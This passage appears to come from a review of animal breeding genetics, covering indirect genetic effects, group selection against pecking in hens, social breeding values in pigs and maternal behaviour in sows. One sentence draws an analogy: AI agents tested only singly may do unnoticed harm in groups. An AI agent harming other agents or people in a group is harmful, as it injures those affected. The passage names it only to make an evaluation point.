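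The effect on the cage's total also depends on group size. The same hen would raise the total by 5 eggs in a cage of two. In a cage of twelve, she would lower it by 45 if she still reduced each mate's output by 5, but Ellen and her co-authors expect that, for most traits, the effect on each mate is smaller in larger groups.

### When selecting the best individual backfires

Real hens vary in both D and S, so the outcome depends on how the two go together. If group mates are unrelated and the breeder selects on individual records, the change in average output has the same sign as

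σD² + (n - 1) × σDS

where σD² is the variance of direct effects and σDS is the covariance between an animal's direct and indirect effects. The covariance is negative if animals with good genes for their own output tend to harm their mates. Output falls when it is negative enough to outweigh σD².

For example, suppose that in cages of four the standard deviation is 10 eggs for direct effects and 5 eggs per mate for indirect effects. Selection lowers output if the genetic correlation between direct and indirect effects is below about -0.67. At -0.8 the expression equals 100 - 120 = -20, so output falls even though the breeder picks the best layers.

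At a correlation of -0.3, the expression equals 100 - 45 = 55, and output rises. But the covariance is still negative, so the hens also harm each other more with each generation, which a breeder who looked only at egg records would miss.

Housing relatives together reduces the problem. A hen with genes for harming her mates then probably lives with sisters that carry the same genes, so the harm shows up in her own record. With relatedness r between group mates, the expression becomes

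r × σT² + (1 - r) × (σD² + (n - 1) × σDS)

where σT² is the variance of total breeding values. At the correlation of -0.8, σT² is 85 and the result is about +6 for half sisters (r = 0.25) and +33 for full sisters (r = 0.5), instead of -20 for unrelated hens.

Ellen and colleagues made the same kind of calculation with published estimates for survival in hens that peck each other to death. The table gives the predicted change in survival time, in days per generation, at a selection intensity of 1.

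| Method and type of hen | Unrelated mates | Half sisters | Full sisters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best individuals, purebred | 9.7 | 12.6 | 15.5 |
| Best individuals, crossbred | -8.1 | 0.0 | 8.1 |
| Best groups, purebred | 9.6 | 16.1 | 22.1 |
| Best groups, crossbred | 10.5 | 17.5 | 24.1 |

The crossbred hens with good genes for their own survival tended to shorten the lives of their group mates, with genetic correlations between -0.37 and -0.83. In purebred hens, the correlations ranged from -0.31 to 0.18 and did not differ significantly from zero. This difference matters because commercial farms keep crossbred hens, while breeders select mainly among purebred ones.

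Muir tested the theory in 2005 with Japanese quail in groups of 16, selecting for body weight at 43 days. In one line, the parents were the birds with the best estimated total breeding values. In the other, they were the birds with the best direct effects on their own growth. After six generations, the first line had become significantly heavier and its mortality had fallen slightly. The second line had not become heavier, and its mortality had risen.

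In a later quail experiment, Muir and co-workers ignored indirect effects in the calculations but varied the housing. Body weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection when group mates were related and by 0.13 grams when they were unrelated. Mortality was 6.6 percent in the related groups and 8.5 percent in the unrelated ones.

### Has selection for eggs made hens more aggressive?

Quail experiments show the effects selection can have, but they don't measure its effects in commercial hens. Craig and co-workers reported in 1975 that selection for early egg production had made hens more aggressive and dominant. Rauw and colleagues also cite evidence that hens selected for higher egg output, which start to lay earlier, are more dominant and aggressive than unselected hens.

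Another experiment used White Leghorns selected for high egg number and slightly larger eggs. The control line had been separated from the same population in 1958 and bred at random for ten generations. The selected hens began laying 12 days earlier than the controls, but the two lines were similar in body size. The researchers put four hungry hens from each line in a pen with a food trough that only some of them could reach, and ranked the hens by how long they spent eating. The selected line ranked higher in all 20 pens.

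This is a strong result because the lines had the same ancestry and size does not explain it. It could still be due to genetic drift, since only one line was selected. The test also measured success at the trough rather than aggression. Hens that lay more eggs need more feed, so the selected hens may have been hungrier.

In *Social behaviour of domestic animals II*, McBride (1964) found that hens' aggressiveness scores were related to egg number and egg weight on the floor but not in cages. If dominant hens lay more only where they can keep others from feed or nests, selecting the best layers on the floor would favor dominance more than selecting them in cages.

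Housing hens in single cages in the nucleus keeps competition from distorting their individual records, but it also hides any harm a hen would do in a group. Selection could still change aggressiveness in the line through pleiotropy or linkage. Developers who test AI agents only one at a time may similarly miss harm the agents would do in a group.

The evidence from commercial lines is contradictory. *The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress* cites a study of Dekalb XL hens, a former commercial line. Over more than 20 years of selection, their egg production rose significantly, and deaths from aggression, severe feather pecking and cannibalism rose about tenfold in hens with untrimmed beaks. The tenfold figure combines all three behaviors, so it does not show how much aggression alone increased.

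Anderson, Jones and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Genetic Selection on Behavioral Profiles of Single Comb White Leghorn*, found no such change when they compared a commercial line from the 1990s with three control strains, formed in 1950, 1959 and 1972 from the popular layers of the time. The commercial line shared ancestors with all three. The researchers watched 192 hens, six to a cage, from 22 to 90 weeks of age. The strains did not differ in aggressive acts, submissive acts, feather pecking or fearfulness, and the researchers concluded that selection for production had not affected behavior patterns.

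That conclusion is too strong. Each strain had only 48 hens in two blocks of four cages, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The researchers also observed only cages in which the number of hens stayed constant, which would have excluded any cage where a hen had been pecked to death. Still, it would not be surprising if the strains really did not differ. Anderson and co-authors note that breeding companies had also selected for survival in competitive group cages, which would have counteracted an increase in harmful behavior.

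The effect on aggression also depends on which trait is selected. Rauw and co-authors report that selection for body weight in young poultry reduced aggressive interactions in one study, and that hens from a feed-efficient line were less aggressive than hens from an inefficient one. The evidence that selection increases aggression is therefore strongest for early and high egg production, though those experiments used only a few lines.

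### Group selection in multiple-hen cages

If selecting individuals favors harmful hens, selecting whole groups should favor hens that get along. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes a program that began with White Leghorns in 1982. Each sire's daughters lived together in a cage of nine, and Muir kept or rejected the family as a unit based on its survival and egg production, so an aggressive hen's extra eggs could not get her selected if her sisters died.

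| Measure over one year | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average survival | 169 days | 348 days |
| Laying rate, eggs per 100 hens per day | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Egg mass | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

The average number of eggs per hen housed includes hens that died early, so much of its increase came from better survival. If the laying rate had stayed at 52%, an average survival of 348 days would have given about 181 eggs. Faster laying added about 56 more. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation, while the laying rate continued to rise.

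An unselected control line, whose hens lived alone, had a similar mortality of 9.1 percent in the sixth generation. This suggests that the selected hens hardly killed each other, and Muir inferred that breeders might no longer need to trim their beaks. But the fall in mortality from 68 percent was measured between hens from different years, with no control hens in group cages over the same period. Changes in lighting, feed or disease could also have contributed, so it is impossible to say how much of the fall was genetic.

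In a companion paper, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Craig and Muir (1996) put hens from the seventh generation of group selection, control hens and hens of a commercial strain in cages of twelve, all with intact beaks. The group-selected hens fought and threatened each other less than the controls did, and the commercial hens did so the most. Ellen and co-authors add that the selected hens had better plumage than the other two stocks. Since the control line came from the same stock as the selected hens and lived in the same conditions, selection probably made the hens more peaceful. The commercial strain had a different ancestry, so its aggressiveness is only weak evidence about the effects of selection for egg production.

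When the researchers tested birds in pairs, however, selected and control hens were equally aggressive, and selected males were more aggressive than control males and usually dominated them. Selection seems to have changed how hens treated their mates in a crowded cage without making the line less aggressive in general. Genetic drift may also explain the males' behavior. A breeder who judged the program by pair contests would have concluded that it had failed.

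Group selection increases inbreeding, because choosing whole families means that the next generation descends from fewer of them. It also requires breeders to house their candidates in groups, where they cannot easily record each hen's eggs.

### The Dutch low-mortality line

Researchers in the Netherlands tried a method that lets breeding candidates stay in single cages. They judged each candidate by how long her relatives with intact beaks survived in family cages. Breeding from families with long survival produced the low-mortality line. In the first, fifth and sixth generations, the researchers also bred a control group and a low-survival line.

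| Generation | High line minus control | Control minus low line | High line minus low line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 days | 16 days | 29 days |
| 5 | -12 days | 40 days | 28 days |
| 6 | 19 days | 7 days | 26 days |

The high line outlived the low line by almost the same margin each time, but in the fifth generation it died sooner than the control group. Progress was slow partly because selection was weak. Most survival data only becomes available late in a hen's life, and the researchers often had to choose parents before then.

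The hens lived at three locations during the program, and location affected survival so much that Ellen, Visscher and Bijma could not calculate the total response over six generations (*Genetic selection on social genetic effects to reduce feather pecking in layers*). Muir's comparison between generations calls for caution for the same reason, although the change he found was far larger.

The Dutch hens became less fearful, although nobody had selected them for low fear. In the second generation, hens of the high line showed less fear-related behavior than hens of the founder line. Later tests on relatives of the fourth generation confirmed this in adults and in young birds that had not yet developed cannibalism. The result in young birds rules out the possibility that the hens were calmer only because fewer of their mates had attacked them. The high-line birds also reacted less to being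 held by a person and had fewer wounds on their combs and toes.

Fearfulness may therefore be genetically correlated with survival in a group, although feather pecking has no consistent link to fear in the Danish lines. All the Dutch tests used a single selected line, so genetic drift could also explain the change. In Craig and Muir's tests, the group-selected hens usually did not differ from controls in fearfulness, so selection for survival can evidently reduce fighting without reducing fear.

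### Social breeding values in pigs

Aggression is heritable in pigs. Unfamiliar pigs fight when farmers mix them, and Rydhmer cites heritabilities of 0.20 for attacks and 0.16 for two-sided fights among young females. Breeders who select directly against aggression have to observe the pigs fighting. They can instead estimate a pig's social breeding value for growth, which is the indirect effect of its genes on the daily growth of each pen mate. This requires only weights, pedigrees and records of which pigs shared a pen.

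Two experiments tested whether pigs with high social breeding values behave better. In *Indirect Genetic Effects for Growth Rate in Domestic Pigs*, Camerlink, Ursinus and colleagues (2014) mated Dutch boars and sows with extreme social breeding values to produce a high and a low group, while keeping direct genetic effects on growth equal. Each pig in the high group was expected to raise the growth of each of its five pen mates by 2.8 grams per day more than a pig in the low group would, or 14 grams per day in total. Half the pens were bare and half had straw and wood shavings.

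In *Selection for social genetic effects in purebred pigs improves behaviour and handling*, Nielsen, Horndrup and colleagues (2023) studied crossbred castrated males on a commercial Danish farm. The expected difference was 1.6 grams per day for each group mate. They examined the pigs one day and seven weeks after the move to the finishing unit, where pigs stay until slaughter.

| | Dutch experiment | Danish experiment |
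|---|---|---|
| Pigs and pens | 480 pigs, 80 pens | About 4,700 pigs, 274 pens |
| Aggressive biting | 40% less in the high group | Not recorded |
| Ears | 27% less ear biting | Fewer lesions on day 1, no significant effect at week 7 |
| Tails | Damage score 2.0 versus 2.2, no difference in observed biting | No significant effect |
| Weighing crate | Not recorded | No effect on day 1, calmer at week 7 |

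The Dutch percentages apply to pigs between 8 and 23 weeks of age. Observers recorded each pig's behavior every two minutes, and aggressive biting was rare, making up less than 0.05 percent of the records in most groups. They recorded roughly 30 bites in the high group and 60 in the low group. Aggressive behavior as a whole did not differ significantly, and the high group did not grow faster. The researchers tested about 30 behaviors, so one or two would probably have differed by chance.

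The high group also chewed 40 percent less on the toys in the pen and destroyed 30 percent fewer jute sacks. Camerlink and colleagues suggest that selection changed the pigs' internal state, such as their level of frustration, and not only their social behavior. This would explain why pigs that bit each other less also bit objects less.

Straw reduced tail damage about five times as much as selection did, from an average score of 2.6 in bare pens to 1.6 in pens with straw. The two effects were additive, so a farmer could use both. The researchers gave all the pens chewing material and removed badly bitten pigs, which may have hidden some of the genetic difference in growth and tail damage. They removed six pigs with shortened tails from the high group and three from the low group, even though the high group had the better average score, but these numbers are too small to mean much.

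The Danish results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. According to the summary, pigs with high social breeding values had fewer ear lesions after seven weeks, but the detailed results show this effect only on the first day. An increase of two units in the average social breeding value meant about one fewer pig with ear lesions in a pen of 17, a barely significant result (p = 0.049).

Even that probability may be too favorable. The researchers raised the pigs in one high and one low pen per week and then divided each group between finishing pens. Many of the wounds they counted on the first day could date from the earlier pens, so finishing pens with pigs from the same earlier pen were not fully independent. This is less of a problem for the calmer behavior in the weighing crate at week seven, because the pigs had lived apart for longer by then.

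Nielsen and colleagues attribute the lack of an effect on tail biting to the small number of bitten pigs. This is possible, but 726 pigs had tail injuries on the first day, and the estimated effect that day was slightly unfavorable. The two experiments provide evidence of a small reduction in ear biting and perhaps of easier handling, but not enough to conclude that selecting on social breeding values for growth would reduce tail biting on farms.

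### When direct and indirect effects do not conflict

The individuals that do best in a group do not always harm their group mates. In mink, the genetic correlation between direct and indirect effects on bite marks was 0.90, so animals that bit more were also bitten more. Selecting mink with few bite marks would therefore also reduce biting. The genetic correlation between biting and being bitten is unknown in pigs. If it is similar to that in mink, selecting pigs with undamaged tails would also reduce the number of biters.

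Several studies of growth in pigs found correlations close to zero between direct and indirect effects, and one found a correlation of 0.24. In those populations, breeding from the fastest growers should improve pigs' effect on their mates' growth or leave it about the same. This is more likely when feed is plentiful, because a pig that eats its fill then takes nothing from the others. The conflict between a pig's own growth and that of its mates should be worse where feed or trough space is limited.

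Nielsen and co-authors are less optimistic. In their experiment, pens with low social breeding values had much higher direct breeding values for growth (42.2 versus 17.0), and they infer that ordinary selection for growth is slowly making pigs worse pen mates. This inference is uncertain because the researchers chose parents from the extremes of one estimate and calculated both estimates from the same growth records, so errors in one may have affected the other. The correlation between direct and social breeding values may also differ between breeds.

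Indirect effects are useful to breeders even where no conflict exists. In one pig population, the heritable variation in growth equaled 20 percent of the observed variation under the ordinary model and 59 percent when the researchers included indirect effects. A figure that includes indirect effects can exceed 100 percent, as it did in quail, because one animal's genes affect the records of several others.

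### Aggression of broiler breeder males toward hens

Some male broiler breeders, the parents of broilers, attack hens during mating, which injures and chronically stresses the hens and reduces reproduction. *Aggressive Mating Behavior in Roosters (Gallus gallus domesticus)* attributes an increase in this aggression to intensive selection for productivity.

The model of competition between group mates can describe the damage broiler males do to hens, but it does not explain why that damage would have increased. A male's genes affect the survival and egg output of the hens around him, which is formally an indirect genetic effect. But breeders choose broiler males mainly for growth and meat yield, which they measure before the males mate. Injuring a hen later adds nothing to a male's growth record, and it may reduce the number of his offspring.

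One possible explanation is that selecting young birds for growth also changed adult mating behavior, a correlated response that nobody noticed until the males were placed with hens. The Dutch and American group-selection experiments do not test this explanation, because they selected laying hens for survival.

Hunger from restricted feeding could instead explain the aggression, because hungry males may be more aggressive whatever their genes for mating behavior. In that case, selection would still be an indirect cause, since it created the large appetite that makes restriction necessary. Farmers could then reduce the aggression through feeding, without changing the breeding goal.

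The males' bodies could also be responsible. In turkeys, selection changed body shape so much that artificial insemination replaced natural mating. Broiler males still mate naturally, but a heavy male with a broad breast may have trouble mounting. Hens may avoid him, and he may then use more force. This could be worse if the housing leaves hens no room to escape, or if the males mature before the hens are ready to mate.

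An experiment could separate these explanations by raising modern broiler males and males from an old control line on either full or restricted feed, then housing them with the same kind of hens. If hunger is the cause, restricted males of both lines should be more aggressive than fully fed ones. If modern males attack hens more than control males do on both diets, the cause is more likely to be inherited, and comparing light and heavy males within each line could show whether body size explains the difference.

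## Maternal behavior in sows and hens

Some sows attack their own newborn piglets, and many more crush a few by lying on them. In many herds, up to 20 percent of the piglets born alive die before weaning. The evidence that production selection has made sows worse mothers is thin and partly contradictory. The change in hens is much clearer. Most commercial layers no longer sit on their eggs, but breeders wanted this change.

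### What a sow does for her piglets

*Genetic Aspects of Maternal Ability in Sows* (Grandinson, 2003) describes how sows behave when they can roam. In the day before farrowing (giving birth), a sow leaves her group, sometimes walks more than 6 km, and builds a nest by digging a shallow hollow and filling it with leaves and grass. Indoor sows root and paw at the floor even without nesting material. Those given straw or sawdust are more active before the birth and quieter during it, so they are less likely to crush a piglet.

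A careful sow roots with her snout to move the piglets before she lies down. Others drop straight down from standing or roll over quickly. A farrowing crate restricts these movements and can hide how careful a sow is. If a sow traps a piglet, its survival depends on how soon she gets up in response to its screams. Researchers test this response by playing a recorded scream to a sow lying on her side.

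Sows nurse about once an hour, and the milk flows for only 10 to 20 seconds each time. A sow that nurses well grunts rhythmically while the piglets massage the udder, and lies so they can reach both rows of teats.

Savaging is an attack on newborn piglets that wounds or kills them. Rydhmer estimates that it occurs in 5 to 11 percent of sows with their first litter. *Behaviour Genetics of Pigs* (Budimir, Kralik and Margeta, 2013) cites figures that fall from 12.8 percent in the first litter to 7.5 percent in the second and 4.5 percent in the third. Sows may learn to accept piglets, but culling the worst sows after the first litter would also lower the later figures.

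Piglet deaths are an imperfect measure of these behaviors. A hungry piglet stays close to the udder and moves slowly, so a sow may crush a piglet that was already starving.

### Low heritabilities and uncertain correlations

Rydhmer's review draws on studies of maternal behavior by Hellbrügge, Vangen, Gäde, Stratz and their co-workers. The table combines their estimates with Grandinson's and with those from two older studies of savaging, one by Knap and Merks and one by van der Steen and co-workers.

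| Behavior | Heritability | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to a recorded distress call | 0.13 | Hellbrügge |
| Carefulness among the piglets, as farmers recorded it | 0.1 to 0.2 | Vangen |
| Nursing, as farmers judged it | 0.10 | Stratz |
| Reaction when a person handles the piglets | 0.01 | Grandinson |
| Savaging | 0.02 | Gäde |
| Savaging, older estimates | 0.12 to 0.9 | Knap and Merks; van der Steen |

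Most heritability estimates for maternal behaviors are low but not zero, so selection could change the behaviors slowly. Estimates from small samples can be much higher. In *Genetic Determination of Maternal Behaviour in Pigs*, Maffezzini, Khayatzadeh and colleagues estimated a heritability of 0.36 for whether Swiss Landrace sows grunt or call before lying down, but the 95 percent interval ran from 0.07 to 0.63.

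The heritability estimates for savaging disagree the most, and the difference between the yes-or-no and liability scales explains little of the disagreement. If 10 percent of sows savage their piglets and Gäde's 0.02 refers to the yes-or-no trait, the conversion used for tail biting gives only about 0.06 for liability. In van der Steen's study, daughters of aggressive sows were aggressive twice as often as daughters of other sows. At the same 10 percent, this would imply a heritability of about 0.4 for liability, provided mothers and daughters did not resemble each other for non-genetic reasons, such as living on the same farm.

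Farmers already select against savaging because they avoid keeping the daughters of sows that do it (Rydhmer; Canario et al., 2020). Production selection would have had to outweigh this to make savaging more common.

Gäde and co-workers estimated the genetic correlation between savaging and litter size at -0.34, so genes for larger litters tended to go with less savaging. If we assume that litter size has a heritability of 0.1 and that a breeder selects on it with an intensity of 1, savaging would fall by about 0.015 standard deviations per generation. In a herd where 10 percent of sows savage, that is a drop of roughly half a percentage point, which is too small to notice on a farm. The correlation is also unlikely to be precise, because one of the two heritabilities is so close to zero.

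Most of these correlations are estimated too imprecisely to be of much use to a breeder. Hellbrügge and co-workers tested about a thousand German Landrace sows in a nucleus herd, a large sample for a behavioral study. The genetic correlation between a sow's reaction to unfamiliar music and the survival of her piglets was 0.26, with a standard error of 0.18. Two standard errors either way give a range from -0.10 to 0.62, so the true value could be zero or fairly strong. The correlation between survival and the sow's reaction to separation from her piglets was 0.44, with a standard error of 0.31.

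Breeders who want calmer sows face the same uncertainty. *Genetic associations between maternal traits and aggressive behaviour in Large White sows* reports that sows genetically less prone to attack other sows tended to react more strongly when separated from their piglets, but the estimated correlations were imprecise (-0.22 ± 0.26 for attacks and -0.41 ± 0.33 for two-sided fights). It is also unclear whether a strong reaction is desirable, since Rydhmer notes that it seemed to be genetically associated with becoming a "problem sow," one that needs extra work from staff.

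Aggression toward people may be linked with piglet survival too. Maffezzini and colleagues found an unfavorable genetic correlation between the two, so breeding sows that are safer to handle might reduce piglet survival. Grandinson estimated the same correlation at zero, but with very wide uncertainty, and also found that sows with genes for avoiding people tended to lose more piglets. If production selection changes fearfulness, it could therefore change maternal success.

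### Sows of 1977 and 1998

The correlations above relate maternal behavior to piglet survival, litter size or aggression. They do not show whether selection for leanness or growth weakened maternal care. Determining that requires comparing sows with different selection histories.

Canario, Bidanel and Rydhmer (2014), in *Genetic trends in maternal and neonatal behaviors*, used stored semen to compare descendants of French Large White boars born in 1977 and in 1998. They filmed the sows for the first six hours of farrowing. French breeders had selected for growth, feed efficiency and leanness until the mid-1980s, then added meat quality and put strong emphasis on litter size. All the sows farrowed in crates with a little straw.

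| Measure | 1977 type | 1998 type | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching piglets, first litter | 37.9 min | 17.7 min | 0.003 |
| Watching piglets, second litter | 9.7 min | 13.3 min | 0.37 |
| Responding to an approaching piglet, first litter | 67% | 72% | 0.21 |
| Responding to an approaching piglet, second litter | 48% | 64% | 0.01 |
| Rooting, second litter | 11.4 min | 2.4 min | 0.001 |
| Live-born piglets that died within two days, per litter | 0.85 | 1.12 | 0.43 |

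The modern sows watched their first litters less but responded more often to the piglets in their second. Savaging caused one death in each line. The watching result is striking, but it comes from eight old-type and six modern sows, and the researchers compared the lines on dozens of measures. As in the other studies of these pigs, the lines differ by only about half the real genetic change, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate effects.

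Watching is also a doubtful measure of care. In both lines, sows that watched their piglets more had fewer stillbirths, but watching cannot save a piglet that dies before or during birth. An easy birth probably leaves a sow with more live piglets and more energy to attend to them.

The French researchers suggested that modern sows are more anxious, partly on the grounds that they may delay farrowing until people have left. Modern sows began 66 percent of their farrowings outside staff hours, compared with 46 percent for the old type. But staff worked only seven hours a day, so 71 percent of farrowings would begin outside those hours if they were spread evenly over the day. The modern sows were close to that figure, while the old-type sows farrowed unusually often during staff hours. The modern sows also had lower stress hormone levels in this experiment, which fits poorly with greater anxiety.

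The piglets had changed more consistently than the sows. Modern newborns moved and called less in both litters, and in second litters more of them had trouble breathing. Stillbirths had risen by an estimated 1.34 per litter over the 21 years. Grandinson cites two other experiments in which selection for lean growth produced heavier piglets but more stillbirths. In one of them, more piglets also died before weaning. Piglets from lean lines have proportionally less fat at birth and seem less mature. Larger litters also raise piglet deaths even if the sow's care is unchanged, because more piglets, often smaller ones, compete for the same milk.

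McPhee and co-workers compared sows from lines selected for high and low lean growth. According to the French paper, the high-growth sows were less active at farrowing and more responsive to their piglets. The lower activity fits the pattern in feed-efficient pigs, but the greater responsiveness is the opposite of what we would expect if leanness weakened maternal care. The two experiments give good reason to think that modern sows move less while giving birth, but little evidence that their maternal care has declined.

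### Domestic sows and wild boar crosses

In 1999, Gustafsson and co-workers tested whether breeding had badly damaged maternal behavior in domestic sows by comparing them with sows that had wild ancestry. Andersson (2000) describes the experiment in *Domestication Effects on Behaviour*. The researchers mated Dutch Landrace sows with either domestic or wild boars. The daughters all had domestic mothers and grew up in the same outdoor enclosure, so upbringing does not explain the differences between them. The researchers then compared seven domestic daughters with seven half-wild ones when they had their own litters, in huts with straw.

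Half-wild and domestic sows did not differ in how often they pawed, carried material or rooted while building nests. They also did not differ in how often they nursed in the first week or in the share of nursings that gave no milk. The half-wild sows touched noses with their piglets more often and moved around more. The domestic sows let their piglets massage the udder for longer after the milk had stopped and ended fewer nursings. Andersson interprets the longer massage as a greater investment in the current litter, which would make the domestic sows better mothers in this respect.

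*Dimensions of maternal behaviour characteristics* (Spinka, 2000) also compared seven domestic sows with seven half-wild sows. The two groups responded about equally to the calls of squeezed piglets and to a person in the nest. The half-wild sows again ended more of the nursings, and they stood up and lay down more often at night. Both studies probably used the same 14 sows, since their research teams overlapped, so their agreement adds little evidence.

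The comparison covers thousands of years of domestication as well as recent selection for output. That is usually a weakness, but here it makes the lack of large differences more informative, because recent selection should have added to any harm from domestication. However, with only seven sows of each type, a study can usually detect only differences larger than about 1.6 standard deviations. The half-wild sows also carried only half of the wild boar's genes, so even a large difference between pure types could have gone unnoticed.

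Savaging can occur without domestication. Prairie Swine Centre's *Farrowing and Savaging in Wild Boar Sows* (1999) describes 24 captive wild boar sows that researchers filmed during their first farrowing. Eight were aggressive toward their piglets, and one of the three genetic lines was more aggressive than the others. The most aggressive sows took longer to farrow and changed posture more often. These results do not show that wild boar savage more than domestic pigs, because the eight included moderately aggressive sows and all of them farrowed in small pens. Production selection could still have made savaging more or less common.

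### Good mothers outdoors that savaged piglets indoors

Breeders can also select directly for piglet survival, which is easier to record than the sow's behavior. In *Genetic and environmental effects on piglet survival and maternal behaviour*, Baxter, Jarvis and colleagues (2011) compared sows from a line selected this way with a control line. The selected sows came from outdoor stock. The study used 65 sows with their first litters and 757 piglets. Some sows farrowed outdoors and others in indoor pens without crates.

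| | Control line | High-survival line |
|---|---|---|
| Piglet deaths outdoors | 17.9% | 12.2% |
| Piglet deaths indoors | 12.3% | 14.9% |
| Savaging outdoors | No | No |
| Savaging indoors | No | Yes |

The difference in piglet deaths was borderline outdoors (p = 0.058), and there was no clear difference indoors. In both settings, the control sows were more likely to crush piglets when they changed posture during farrowing. The high-survival sows therefore seem to have been more careful mothers, but some attacked their piglets when they farrowed indoors.

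A breeder who had recorded this line only outdoors would have had no reason to expect savaging. This is a genotype-by-environment interaction, in which the difference between two genetic types depends on where they live. The sows may inherit a strong reaction to piglets. Rydhmer notes that sows that savage are generally more active and more responsive to piglets than other sows. Outdoors, such a sow may get up quickly when a piglet screams, but in a strange pen she may treat the piglet as a threat.

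Rydhmer also considers whether these sows coped poorly with confinement and pressure. If so, larger litters should make savaging worse, which conflicts with Gäde's correlation of -0.34. The conflict may not be serious, because savaging happens around the birth, before a large litter has drawn heavily on the sow's milk. Genetic drift is another possible explanation, since there was only one selected line, with perhaps 16 sows in each combination of line and housing.

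Rydhmer suggests that breeders select on piglet survival and growth instead of adding behavioral tests to their programs. Baxter and colleagues' results do not rule this out, but show that breeders need to record survival in the kind of housing where the sows will farrow. This matters more as farms stop using crates.

### How hens lost broodiness

Broodiness is the tendency of a hen to stop laying, sit on her eggs and then care for the chicks. Andersson describes how junglefowl hens lay eight to ten eggs, incubate them for 21 days and then lead the chicks around, draw their attention to food and watch for intruders. Broodiness is expensive for an egg producer because a hen that lays 300 eggs a year would lay about 17 fewer during three weeks of incubation, and would lose more laying time if she went on to raise the chicks.

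Until artificial incubators became common in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, farmers needed broody hens to hatch the next generation. After that, breeders culled broody hens, and selection on egg records also reduced broodiness. Breeders knew in advance that more eggs would mean less brooding and wanted both changes, whereas the relation of fearfulness and feather pecking to egg number is still uncertain.

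The loss of broodiness is inherited and incomplete. White Leghorns rarely go broody, but hens of many small breeds still do. Andersson, for example, used Swedish Bantam hens to hatch and raise the chicks for experiments on domestication. The hormone prolactin helps to start and maintain incubation and suppresses the hormones that keep a hen laying.

Genes outside the Z sex chromosome must play a large part in broodiness, although geneticists once suspected a major gene on the Z. A hen inherits her only Z chromosome from her father, so if such a gene controlled broodiness, crossing a broody breed with a non-broody one should produce broody daughters only when the father is from the broody breed. In crosses between White Leghorns and bantams, daughters went broody whichever breed the father came from.

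### Chicks that grow up without a hen

Breeders set out to end broodiness, perhaps without intending to affect the chicks. Commercial chicks hatch in incubators and never meet a mother hen. *Review of rearing-related factors affecting the welfare of laying hens* (Janczak and Riber, 2015) reports that chicks start pecking and learning what to peck within their first 24 hours. They also begin to form attachments to other birds and to avoid people and unfamiliar objects. A mother hen would normally guide much of this by pecking at food and calling the chicks to it. Without her, chicks may learn to peck at each other instead.

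In experiments, chicks raised with a foster hen have tended to peck feathers less than chicks raised without one, and several experiments also found them less fearful. In Rodenburg's work on selection and brooding, chicks from the Dutch low-mortality line and from an unselected line grew up either with or without a foster hen. This design can separate inherited differences from the effects of missing maternal care, which a comparison of farm flocks cannot do. Selection and foster hens have each reduced feather pecking, so neither genes nor the lack of a mother fully explains it.

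Early pecking problems often last. Janczak and Riber cite a study in which 71 percent of flocks with no feather damage during rearing also had no feather pecking problems while laying. Among flocks that already pecked feathers during rearing, the risk of continued problems was 90 percent. These figures suggest that the first weeks are a sensible time to intervene, but they do not show that early experience causes later pecking, since a flock with a strong inherited tendency to peck would peck at both ages.

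Chicks probably grow up without hens mainly because of artificial incubation, not selection against broodiness. An incubator hatches thousands of eggs at once, while a hen covers about a dozen, so hatcheries would have separated chicks from hens even if every hen still wanted to sit. The effect of growing up without a hen is also not a correlated response, because it doesn't depend on a change in the chicks' own genes. A chick from a line that has lost broodiness can still benefit from a foster hen of another breed.

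## Why behavior was rarely recorded, and how it is recorded now

Breeders tracked broodiness because a hen that sits on her eggs leaves a gap in her egg record. Fearfulness, tail biting and feather pecking leave no such obvious gap, so a breeder has to pay someone to look for them. Breeders and researchers give several reasons why this was seldom done, some of which apply well to one behavior and hardly at all to another.

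### The labor of watching animals

The Farm Animal Welfare Committee's *Opinion on the welfare implications of breeding and breeding technologies* (2012) advised the British government and drew on evidence from breeding companies. It concluded that the difficulty and cost of measuring behaviors such as tail biting and feather pecking outweighed the expected economic benefits.

Identifying tail biters takes a lot of observation time. In the Finnish study of outbreaks, it took nearly five minutes per pig, even though the farm had a history of biting. On most farms, observers would spend many hours without seeing a bite. They would also need to watch the same pigs more than once, because pigs can start biting later.

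Aggression takes much less time to record. Rydhmer describes work by Appel and co-workers, who scored how gilts (young sows that have not yet had a litter) behaved when they met unfamiliar gilts. In their 2016 study, scoring took less than two minutes per gilt, and they considered large-scale recording feasible. At that rate, scoring 5,000 gilts a year in a nucleus herd would take about 170 hours, or roughly a month of one person's time. Their earlier work had found a genetic correlation of 0.95 between one-sided attacks and two-sided fights, so a breeder needs to record only one of them. A German breeding organization already records aggression in its nucleus herds and uses the results to select its dam line.

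The two minutes cover one behavior on one occasion, and aggression at weaning has only a low genetic correlation with aggression later in life. Even so, labor is a poor explanation for why most pig breeders ignored aggression between sows, though it better explains why tail biting and feather pecking were rarely recorded.

### Low heritability, rare outbreaks and unknown culprits

Low heritability explains little of why breeders rarely recorded behavior. In one study of about 8,000 sows, cited by Rydhmer, litter size had a heritability of 0.11 to 0.12, which is no higher than many estimates for behavior. Pig breeders still selected successfully for larger litters, and the Farm Animal Welfare Committee lists high piglet mortality among the results. Low heritability slows selection, but breeders have accepted slow progress when a trait was valuable enough.

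The rarity of some behaviors is a more serious obstacle. If a breeder has one record per animal, the correlation between the record and the animal's breeding value is the square root of the heritability. That correlation is 0.59 for lean growth with a heritability of 0.35, but 0.22 for tail biting recorded as a yes-or-no trait in Landrace pigs, with a heritability of 0.05. Most pigs also get the same score for tail biting. If 3.5 percent of pigs bite, the breeder can cull them but cannot rank the other 96.5 percent on their own records. Records of relatives help, but according to Rydhmer, accurate genetic estimates may require data from several thousand pigs.

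Genomic selection makes this easier by reducing the number of records breeders need. They record a trait in a reference population, relate it to DNA markers, and then predict the breeding values of other animals from DNA samples alone. Somebody still has to watch the reference animals. The committee worried that breeders would at first apply genomic selection to the production traits they already recorded, and that the other traits would fall further behind.

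Farm staff who find a wound often do not know which animal caused it, so ordinary farm records list few tail biters or feather peckers. This explanation does not apply to a sow that savages her own litter, a pig that struggles in the weighing crate or a hen that panics when someone opens her cage, because it is obvious which animal is responsible.

### Nucleus animals live differently

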